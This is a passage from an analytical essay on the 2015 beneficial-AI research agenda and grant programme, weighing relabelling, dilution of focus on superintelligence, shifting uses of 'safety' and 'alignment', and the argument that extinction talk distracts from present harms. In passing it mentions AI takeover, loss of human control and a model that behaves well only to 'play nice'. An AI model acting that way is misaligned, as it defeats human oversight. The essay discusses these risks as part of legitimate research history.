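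The argument supports breadth in technical approaches more clearly than it supports work on jobs or liability. But it does make the division in the table above less clear. The staff thought, with low confidence, that the most promising directions included AI systems that can explain their decisions, handle unfamiliar situations, and estimate their own uncertainty. Their examples were the projects of Veloso, Dietterich and Stefano Ermon, which are all near-term, judging by their summaries.

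They also valued the competition as a way to build the field. It was the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and they wanted the academics who applied to feel that it had been worth their time. Their reservations were that the research might turn out to be useless, that attention to the field might lead to bad regulation, and that some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere. The proposals were strong overall, but significantly fewer were very strong than they had expected from the institute's early estimate.

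A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed most of them but named few.

| Open Philanthropy's judgement | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 |
| Policy and strategy projects that it probably would not have funded itself, some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
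| Projects from the effective altruism community, somewhat likely to have gone ahead in some form anyway | 8 |
| Rationality training, which it also went on to fund | 2 |

Open Philanthropy thought four of the 37 projects were especially promising and nine more looked worth funding. That seems a respectable share for research this speculative, but these were judgements of promise rather than results, and Open Philanthropy had little confidence in them because nobody there had evaluated the projects in depth. If its five groups of projects don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37, and the other eight have no verdict.

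It had a little more evidence about its own contribution. About eight of the winning proposals had been below the cut-off when it decided to give. As of their first-year reports, six of these projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also sat on the review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected in the first round. Ten of them passed that round and four won grants.

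The best-known figures in the review, 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, are weak measures that Open Philanthropy took from the institute. The workshop count includes events that grant holders only took part in. The institute's publication list also has 43 entries. If that list is the source of the figure, "peer-reviewed" is too generous, because several entries are working papers or technical reports. One entry is from 2013, two years before the grants. Open Philanthropy used the figures only to give a rough idea of how many researchers had come across AI safety, and they can't support much more than that.

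### Relabelled work

According to the review, Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about relabelling, in which proposals touched on AI safety only in name and made no attempt to find or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable.

This is the best evidence of relabelling in the 2015 programme, but it is weak. Open Philanthropy described relabelling only as a possibility and gave no number. It avoided naming most projects to protect reputations, so nobody else can check its judgement. But that judgement came from people who had read the proposals. Daniel Dewey had helped to write the priorities document and run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he had some reason to judge the competition favourably.

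The papers alone don't show whether the grants led to new work or supported work that would have been done anyway. "Safely Interruptible Agents" and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" are plainly about control and human values. "Closing the gap between short and long xors for model counting" is about a standard problem in automated reasoning. Ermon, whose grant covered this kind of research, had openly proposed to find reasoning methods with guarantees on the quality of their answers, so his paper may be exactly what he promised, even though someone skimming the list might take it for relabelled work. We would need to know what he was planning in 2014 to tell whether he would have written it without the grant.

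The reviewers had some information about this, because every full proposal had to include a short statement of how the project fitted into the applicant's current research and a list of the applicant's other funding. The institute kept the proposals confidential, so they can't be used to answer the question now.

The money could also have changed nothing without any relabelling, by funding work that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy thought the eight projects from the effective altruism community were somewhat likely to have gone ahead in some form without the programme. The people behind them already cared about AI risk, so they had no need to relabel their work. A narrow programme would probably have given them a larger share of the money, so it might have funded even more such work.

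### Effects outside the programme

The best-supported wider effect is on the NSF, where the evidence identifies the people involved and a plausible sequence of events ending in a published document. The NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (August 2015) announced that the agency intended to support research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had pressed for language similar to the institute's call for proposals, and that an NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of the open letter. However, the NSF was adding a topic to an existing programme, which is weaker evidence than new money would be, and near-term researchers already considered the topic respectable.

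The link to DARPA is little more than a guess. Open Philanthropy believed that the agency's programme on explainable AI, which aims at systems that can give reasons for their decisions, "may be related" to the interest and press coverage around the grants, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want such systems.

New research centres are a more visible sign of growth. Besides Bostrom's centre, which the programme paid for, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge the same year. Russell had the programme's largest project grant and taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" that spring, so the programme and the Berkeley centre were plausibly connected. But Open Philanthropy provided most of the Berkeley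 centre's money, and the Leverhulme Trust provided most of the Cambridge centre's. Cambridge also already had a group working on existential risk, which had helped with the Puerto Rico conference. I think the 2015 agenda helped the two centres but did not create them.

The near-term topics also seem to have changed how journalists wrote about Musk's gift. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, Vanian (2015) told *Fortune* readers that the disasters in question were "more practical in nature" than killer robots. His first example was who should get the ticket when a robot runs a red light, and his second was a trading program that could explain its trades. The organisers could count this as a success after the coverage of Musk's "demon" remark. But readers of the article would hardly guess that the largest grant was for a centre on AI that exceeds human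 ability in most domains.

### Did the joint agenda cause the growth?

Some attendees were sure that the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico changed the field. MIRI's director recalled in *An Astounding Year*, from July 2015, that fewer than five people had worked full-time on alignment a year earlier. As far as he could tell, Puerto Rico was the turning point. He had arrived expecting to argue about whether superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there were hard problems ahead and a wish to work on them together.

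His surprise is good evidence, because he had expected the opposite. But MIRI had just won about $300,000 from the programme and was to open a fundraising drive the next day, so he had a strong reason to describe the field as taking off. Almost everyone who reported on the effects of the 2015 agenda had taken part in it, including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which were also judging their own work.

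Several other causes were at work at the same time. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and MIRI's director noted that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all citing it a year later. The book is about long-term risk alone, so near-term topics can't explain its success. Deep learning was also improving quickly, and Selman had already named progress in machine perception as the main reason his colleagues changed their minds. The annual report lists the first workshop on AI, ethics and society, held at AAAI's conference in early 2015, among the effects of the Puerto Rico conference, letters and grants. Academic workshops take months to arrange, so planning for that one probably began before the Puerto Rico conference.

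When it announced the winners, the institute said that widespread agreement among AI researchers had moved Musk to give his $10 million, and quoted him on "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". If so, the breadth of the letter brought in the money. The dates make this less clear, because Musk had discussed the gift with Tegmark in December and announced it before the conference was over. Thousands of signatures can't have persuaded him, because most people hadn't yet seen the letter, but the prospect of agreement among the leading researchers may have.

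Musk was worried about superintelligence well before the 2015 programme, and Open Philanthropy's interest was in catastrophic risk. Both funders might well have paid for a programme on long-term risk alone, so the joint agenda probably did more to bring in people than to bring in money.

A letter about superintelligence alone would probably have had fewer signatures from AI researchers in 2015, but each signature would have been better evidence of what the signer believed. It might have attracted more signatures than the organisers feared, if the mood in Puerto Rico was as MIRI's director described it. But the people there had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, and the much larger number who did not attend may have felt differently.

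The institute's other letters that year allow a rough comparison. By the end of 2015, about 8,600 people had signed the letter on beneficial AI. More than 20,000, including over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, had signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, although it had a single topic and a much more controversial demand. Only about 1,000 had signed a letter on AI and the economy. Support for a narrow letter could therefore vary widely with its subject. The comparison is limited because neither subject is much like superintelligence, and both letters built on the success of the beneficial AI letter.

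It is just as hard to know what a narrower grant programme would have achieved. Funding only the projects in the long-term and "both" groups would have cost about $3.7 million, leaving around $3.5 million of the two funders' money for other long-term proposals. Nobody outside the competition knows how many of the roughly 260 rejected proposals were long-term, or whether those were any good. Nor did anyone ask the near-term winners whether they would have applied to a programme that was only about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute another $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical research on the potential risks of advanced AI, with no mention of jobs or law. But the 2015 programme had already made the subject familiar by then, so the later call can't show what would have happened if the institute had started with a narrow one.

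## Did it weaken the focus on superintelligence?

Some people who worried about superintelligence feared that newcomers to the field would bring their own problems and that the original one would be neglected. Their dilution argument is that adding near-term topics takes effort and clarity away from the problem of controlling superintelligence. Its proponents expect researchers to drift towards present-day problems because those are easier. They also expect "safety" and "alignment" to be used so broadly that the words no longer identify the original, harder problem. And they expect people who dislike what AI companies do in the name of safety to turn against the long-term research too.

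How much the programme weakened the focus on superintelligence depends on which research counts as focused on it. On 11 June 2015, three weeks before the Future of Life Institute named its grant winners, MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, was asked in a public online Q&A whether anybody outside MIRI was working directly on "friendly" AI. Soares replied that there would soon be lots of such people if long-term safety research under the new grants counted. But if the phrase meant working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents, MIRI's own speciality, he said he knew of nobody.

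### Easier problems

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had just joined MIRI, made an early version of the argument at the end of 2015. In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, he wrote that most academics decide what they want to research and then fit their plans to the wording of a grant programme. He warned that if all the new money went to research that was going to happen anyway, AI safety could become a fad, and alarmism would look like nothing more than a way to fund existing work. Open Philanthropy later had much the same worry about relabelling.

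Critch also worried that the newcomers were solving problems that MIRI and its collaborators had already found, but weren't looking for new ones or trying to break the proposed solutions, as a security engineer would. The field might copy MIRI's 2014 list of problems without the self-critical habits that had produced it.

His post was an appeal for donations to MIRI, so he had a reason to stress what only MIRI could do. But it contains good evidence for the other side. Two years earlier, when he raised AI safety with colleagues in machine learning, they often asked whether a superintelligent machine wouldn't realise that harming people was wrong. At the field's largest conference in December 2015, more than half of the people who asked about his research told him it sounded important.

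A workshop on the safety and control of AI, held by the White House and Carnegie Mellon University in June 2016, was less encouraging. According to detailed notes published by one attendee who cared about long-term risk, most of the talks dealt with reliability in systems such as automated vehicles and medical software. Eric Horvitz raised superintelligence and said that scientists should engage with the experts who worried about it, but the subject mostly amused the audience. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon was more worried that a single accident would frighten the public and freeze research. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke about loss of control under the label "medium-term AI safety", and nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed.

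The attendee thought that none of the sceptics knew the arguments about the control problem, the problem of how people could stay in charge of an AI more capable than themselves. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attendee spoke to only about a dozen people from outside the existential risk organisations and later admitted not asking any of them directly. The attendee also blamed newspaper articles about Musk and Hawking, which had probably been most people's first contact with the idea. If that is right, publicity about superintelligence did more harm than discussing it alongside near-term issues such as self-driving cars.

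A speaker who discusses present-day systems may still be interested in future ones. Dario Amodei told the workshop that he saw long-term concerns as extreme cases of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that it was best to start with the safety of current systems.

AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, provided a clearer case of dilution in its reply to a request for public comments that the White House issued the same month. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces part of the reply. Writing for AAAI, Stephen Smith called for a new, funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". But he also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that loss of control of AI was "no different from" loss of control of other autonomous systems.

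The White House took a similar view in October. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks is at least decades away.
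2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks is therefore to attack the milder risks already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, and to invest in some research on longer-term capabilities.

This resembles the near-term-first strategy that Baum later proposed. But Baum hoped that present-day problems would lead people to long-term ones, while the council treated present-day problems as a reason to leave superintelligence out of policy for the time being.

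The argument depends on the second step, which is much more plausible if the first is true. A government with decades to spare can begin by hiring experts and learning to regulate cars. If very capable AI is close, current AI and superintelligence require different policies, because a good privacy law doesn't help anyone decide whether a company may build a system that improves itself. President Obama also counted on having time. In an interview that MIRI quoted, he said that if general intelligence were coming over three or five decades, later generations would be able to see it coming and figure it out.

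Some long-term problems also have no milder version to practise on. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligence in 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that artificial minds will vary in intelligence as much as buildings and ships vary in size. Wealth would buy intelligence, which would bring more wealth, until ordinary humans could no longer follow the most important policy discussions. The 2015 priorities document had also left out this economic worry about superintelligence.

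MIRI called the White House report "very promising", although it could be read as a defeat for people concerned with superintelligence. The council had described an intelligence explosion, recommended some research on longer-term capabilities, and cited a MIRI paper on predictions about AI. MIRI had worked on superintelligence for years with little attention from governments, and was probably comparing the report with that earlier neglect.

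Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found MIRI and signed the 2015 letter, has since become a harsh critic of the field. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, revised in May 2025, argues that people who make today's systems work, or stop robotic cars from running over pedestrians, have no immediate incentive to solve the harder problems. He thinks that almost everyone in AI safety picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise".

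This fits the dilution argument, but it doesn't give much reason to blame the 2015 agenda. Researchers in a field called "superintelligence control" would also need publications and grants, and would also be tempted to choose the parts they could finish. Yudkowsky's claim is hard to test, too, because he thinks the field has no way to recognise real progress. On his view, anyone who cited a result as a counterexample would only show that they couldn't tell whether it was real progress.

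### What happened to the words

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, was a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls that the term "AI safety" caught on around 2015. He sees it as an attempt to make concern about human extinction respectable by including it in a broader category with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He thinks the attempt partly worked, but the broad meaning stuck. His fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI *existential* safety" researcher. People who worried about extinction had popularised the longer phrase to restore the narrower focus.

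Krueger is one participant remembering events from a decade ago, and his example of the broadening is a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, not the open letter. Still, his account fits Tegmark's stated aim of making AI safety mainstream. It also suggests that a term can regain its earlier meaning, since he says many people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction again, although it still covers other topics.

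"Safety" was never an exact word for the problem. According to *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a system can be safe simply because it is too weak to threaten the world. It is much harder to make a system that is both safe and powerful enough to matter. Critics concerned with present harms object that the word can be used too narrowly. If "safety" refers only to human extinction, they say, then discrimination by an AI system doesn't count as a safety problem, even for the people it hurts.

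The change in the meaning of "alignment" has probably done more damage. Researchers adopted the term for the technical problem of making an AI whose goals match yours so well that you can hand power to it. As Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the problem became practical with GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could only continue a text and did not follow plain instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. Alignment methods turned such models into products that anyone could use.

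AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want. Krueger objects that the original problem was getting them to *want* to do what we want. A model can fail to do what we want because it doesn't know how. It can also behave well because it is clever enough to "play nice", which is the case that worries people about superintelligence. When a company calls its model aligned, Krueger says, it means that the model seems that way to the company. Checking whether the model is aligned is a separate problem, and may be harder.

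*AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* describes another confusion, between making an AI do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, and choosing goals that would lead to good outcomes. People merged the two as the word "alignment" became popular. A reader who hears that alignment is going well may therefore conclude that AI will lead to good outcomes, when researchers have only found a better way to make a model obey.

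Krueger notices that all the confusions on his list make the situation look better than it is. This is the best reason to care about the vocabulary. Errors in both directions would be a nuisance, but errors that always reassure people can lead them to underestimate how much money and caution the problem needs.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) makes a similar complaint, though it focuses more on widespread, concrete suffering than on extinction. It describes alignment research as the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

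The 2015 letter shares some of the responsibility. It explained its aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is almost exactly the loose meaning that Krueger objects to. But companies would have needed a word for making their models useful whatever the letter had said. In a discussion headed *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Christiano argued that the term's own community had defined "alignment" badly and smuggled complicated empirical claims into the definitions. He rejected the idea that outsiders had corrupted a clear term. He was sympathetic to using a joke name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which would be hard to dilute, for the narrowest part of the subject.

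### Disputes over products

Christiano (2022) described another danger in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, published that December, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies were using alignment methods to make their chatbots inoffensive, and he worried that people who found these chatbots frustrating would come to think of alignment itself as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it.

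Christiano answered by treating alignment as a purely technical problem, separate from the question of what the designer's aims should be. If researchers solved it, each developer could decide whether its system produced sexual material or gave political opinions, and customers and legislators could influence those choices. As an alignment researcher, Christiano takes no side in those decisions and pushes only for developers not to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%, so he thought it could be very bad if confusion between alignment and company policies undermined efforts to prevent one.

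Christiano accepted alignment research on present-day products and welcomed tests on existing systems as a source of evidence. He was concerned about the public's impression of alignment, and some of the comments under his post suggest that he had reason to be. One reader reported that Stability AI had removed sexual images from its image generator's training data, and that annoyed users were moving towards training their own models. Another complained that alignment now meant forcing AI to express the correct politics. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness had each been a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT. These comments are anecdotes from a website for people with a special interest in AI, so they can't show what the wider public thought.

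Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, soon replied in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*. He accepted Christiano's claim about inoffensive chatbots but thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that the long-term community had made more enemies by failing to engage with near-term work. His evidence was also thin, consisting mainly of some recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who had felt dismissed.

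A reader of Casper's post drew the opposite lesson. The reader wrote that the people building AI regard many near-term campaigners as scolds, so anyone who wants to influence the builders should keep their distance from the campaigners. Both could be right about their own audience, since an alliance that pleases people who study bias may annoy engineers, and keeping apart may do the reverse. The organisers of the 2015 agenda hardly faced this choice, because they were mainly trying to win over AI researchers.

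Something like Christiano's fear came true in American politics. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of the first safety work on language models. Some people responded by relabelling their work "AI security". Krueger isn't sure how well the conflation with "wokeness" worked as a tactic, and he doesn't think it has badly damaged the debate.

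I think the 2015 agenda contributed little to this. A narrower letter in 2015 would not have stopped companies from calling their content policies "safety" in 2022. They had their own commercial reasons for making chatbots polite, and the priorities document did not cover the bias that Krueger mentions.

### Was mainstream standing worth some loss of focus?

A field can also suffer from too much attention to its most alarming topic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, warned of this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he made AI risk one of the organisation's priorities. He wrote that raising the profile of the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate press coverage, which could lead to premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He believed that raising the profile of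 the risks had already led to such press coverage to some degree.

He also thought that research without advice and support from leading AI researchers could do more harm than good, because it might lead people to take all work on risk less seriously. He wanted those researchers to play leading roles, so he and his colleagues went looking for sceptics. They asked 35 researchers to talk and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined. Most of the others had not spent much time on the question.

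The Puerto Rico conference seems to have helped with this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, whose staff had attended, wrote that the conference had drawn prominent people who had not previously shown interest in AI safety, and that many of them seemed to take the issue more seriously afterwards. Together with Critch's comparison of the responses he got before and after, this is reasonable evidence that mainstream standing changed people's views as well as adding signatures.

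But Karnofsky argued for involving mainstream researchers, which is not quite the same as arguing for near-term topics. His own plan was fairly narrow and concentrated on accidents and misuse that could be globally catastrophic. He gave job losses a lower priority because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders. If leading researchers were willing to join a programme like that, the joint agenda was unnecessary, unless they were willing only because of the earlier joint agenda.

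The field may have grown enough to make up for some loss of focus. Critch counted fewer than a dozen people working full-time on safety at the end of 2015. By 2023, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, there were about 300 technical researchers. Even if only one in ten of them worked directly on superintelligence, that would be 30 people, more than twice the 2015 total. But the 2015 agenda was only one cause of this growth, and more researchers doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The same post warns that the main method for aligning current models, which relies on people's ratings of their answers, works pretty well now but probably won't work on superhuman models, because people won't be able to judge those answers reliably.

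Few people in the field seem to regard dilution as its main mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what their community had got wrong. Nine criticised its reliance on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Two of those eight wanted better relations with AI ethics in particular. The summary of common complaints does not include taking on too many present-day topics. However, nobody was available for an interview from MIRI, where one would expect to find people who hold the dilution argument. Many of the experts interviewed would have liked a broader field, but that doesn't show that a narrow one would have been a mistake.

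### Superintelligence in 2026

Superintelligence has not faded from view, as it should have by now if near-term topics had crowded it out. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). On the same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Ten years earlier, the American government had thought that such concerns should have little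 effect on policy.

Specialists are also still worried, though not all of them want more effort on the original problem. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on extinction risk and AI safety, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Half expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033 or earlier. In 2016, the White House had thought it very unlikely that AI would match people across the full range of abilities within 20 years.

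Respondents also said whether each kind of risk should get more or less of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Use of resources | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| Making the long-term future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
| Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

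The question behind the last row was about changes from the present level, so someone could think that misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still think that it already gets its share. The row therefore doesn't necessarily show dilution, even though the long-term part of the 2015 agenda was mostly about this risk. The slight preference for less came almost entirely from people who expected very capable AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

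One critic of the survey also pointed out that the organisers had chosen the guests partly from a circle with similar views, and that memos circulated before the meeting had promoted the danger of human takeover. The survey could not have detected a drift towards near-term concerns, because it asked specialists in existential risk mainly to compare one large long-term danger with another. It does suggest that misaligned AI now competes for attention with other extreme risks, but this is not the competition that worried Critch in 2015.

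The 2015 strategy deserves little credit for any of this. AI has become far more capable since then, and a prime minister would probably be talking about control in 2026 even if the letter had never mentioned jobs or cars, or had never existed. For the same reason, the return of superintelligence to public debate doesn't show that the strategy did no harm. Critch and Yudkowsky were worried about whether researchers would solve the problem, and politicians can discuss it every day without bringing a solution closer. If easier work in the late 2010s delayed progress on the hardest questions by some years, the loss would be methods that OpenAI and the British government could have been using by now.

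## Did it draw attention away from present harms?

Other critics agreed that AI needed scrutiny, but thought superintelligence was getting too much of it while existing systems were already hurting people. They argued that focusing on long-term AI risk diverts attention and money from present harms. This distraction argument applies to talk of AI catastrophe in general, but only partly to the 2015 agenda, which also covered near-term concerns.

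### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made an early version of the argument within weeks of the open letter. Garling (2015), in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*, asked him whether he saw AI as a potential threat. Ng replied that software was becoming more intelligent without becoming sentient, so fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown. He thought the bigger problem was the challenge to labour, and said self-driving vehicles might affect the jobs of 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States. He wanted leaders in government and business to discuss that problem, and called the hype about robots "an unnecessary distraction".

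Ng made his comparison with Mars later that month, in an interview Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*. He said that people may colonise Mars in a few hundred years and overpopulation may then kill many of them, but nobody can work on that productively today. He said AI might also "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on that either.

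One of Ng's two points was that it was too early for useful research. The priorities document was in effect a reply, since it listed problems that researchers could start on. Ng's timescale also looks far too long in 2026, and the concern about control in the document never depended on AI being sentient.

Ng's other point, that talk of killer robots crowds out talk of jobs, could be right even if his first is wrong. But it is an odd objection to the 2015 agenda, which lists labour market forecasting first among its short-term topics. He was complaining about the hype, which the organisers also disliked.

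He was still using the comparison a year later, in a talk that Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. His complaint was sharper by March 2017, when, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious issue of job displacement. Unlike a distraction, which can be accidental, whitewashing suggests that somebody benefits, and later critics emphasised this much more.

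### Crawford and Calo

In June 2016 The New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* by Kate Crawford, the Microsoft researcher whose words Baum later rewrote. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this hand-wringing a distraction from sexism, racism and other discrimination in the algorithms that companies and courts were already using. She concluded that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that the biggest threat to them was perhaps an artificial apex predator. She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

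The 2015 grant programme fits her description well. Musk funded it, Bostrom received a large grant, and no project dealt with discrimination. But the programme diverted money from present harms only if that money would otherwise have been spent on them. Musk gave it because he was worried about superintelligence, and without the programme he probably wouldn't have spent it on research into biased lending software. The programme can fairly be criticised for missing an opportunity to study discrimination, but that is different from diverting money.

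Crawford and Calo (2016) set out the argument more fully that October in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that hospitals and courtrooms were already using autonomous systems, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on people. They described a program for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training data as people who needed further care. They also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged by software that judges used to estimate the risk of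 reoffending.

Crawford and Calo described three usual responses to such problems. Companies complied with laws and industry standards, often only after a scandal. Designers tried to build users' values into a product, which tends to assume that the product should be built. Commentators discussed thought experiments, which had "dominated the public debate". Crawford and Calo considered all three valuable but insufficient. They wanted researchers to draw on law, sociology, anthropology and other fields to study a system's effects on everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation. They wrote that funders "should be investing much more" in this research.

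Crawford and Calo were as critical of the trolley problem as they were of thought experiments about superintelligence. In the trolley problem, someone must choose between letting a runaway trolley hit five people and diverting it to hit one. Commentators had applied it to self-driving cars, but it offers little guidance on whether a city should invest in such cars or in public transport. The same criticism applies to part of the near-term half of the 2015 agenda, because the priorities document asks how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injury against a large material cost. Adding near-term topics to a programme on superintelligence doesn't answer Crawford and Calo's criticism if those topics are also engineers' puzzles.

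Ryan Calo had himself been involved in the beneficial AI programme, having spoken in Puerto Rico and signed the open letter. According to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), he was among several researchers who gave "substantial input" to the priorities document, which acknowledges his feedback and cites his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. Three months after the *Nature* article, he was again among the opening speakers at the Future of Life Institute's conference, according to its programme (2017).

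Calo and Crawford didn't mention the open letter in their *Nature* article, so Calo may have objected to the public debate rather than the research agenda. Either way, the organisers had brought him in as a law professor who cared mostly about present-day systems, and he kept coming back to their meetings while arguing in public that fears about the future were distracting researchers.

### The argument after ChatGPT

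The distraction argument became much more common in 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *Nature* responded with an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

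The editorial went further than Crawford and Calo had. It compared talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's first main complaint as being that such talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

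Huw Price, a philosopher who had been in Puerto Rico, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he took that rate as a very crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. He argued that *Nature*'s editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be sure the risk was that low. I think this is a good reply to anyone who calls the risk imaginary, but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because a real danger can also get more than its share of attention. Price accepted that time and money are finite, and recommended studying short-term and long-term risks together.

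Critics rarely explained how the distraction was supposed to work. An exception was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, one of whom, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had also been in Puerto Rico. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is surely true, but it doesn't show which concerns get less attention when people worry about extinction. That worry might replace concern about biased software or about something unrelated to AI. It might also make people more suspicious of AI in general and so help the campaign against bias.

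Talk of catastrophe might draw attention away from present harms in four ways. It might make the public care less about them, push them out of the news, take money from the people who study them, or lead governments to neglect them.

### Public concern

The best evidence is about the first claim. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

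Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style the same across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

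Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected these ratings. The P value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested.

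| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
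| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
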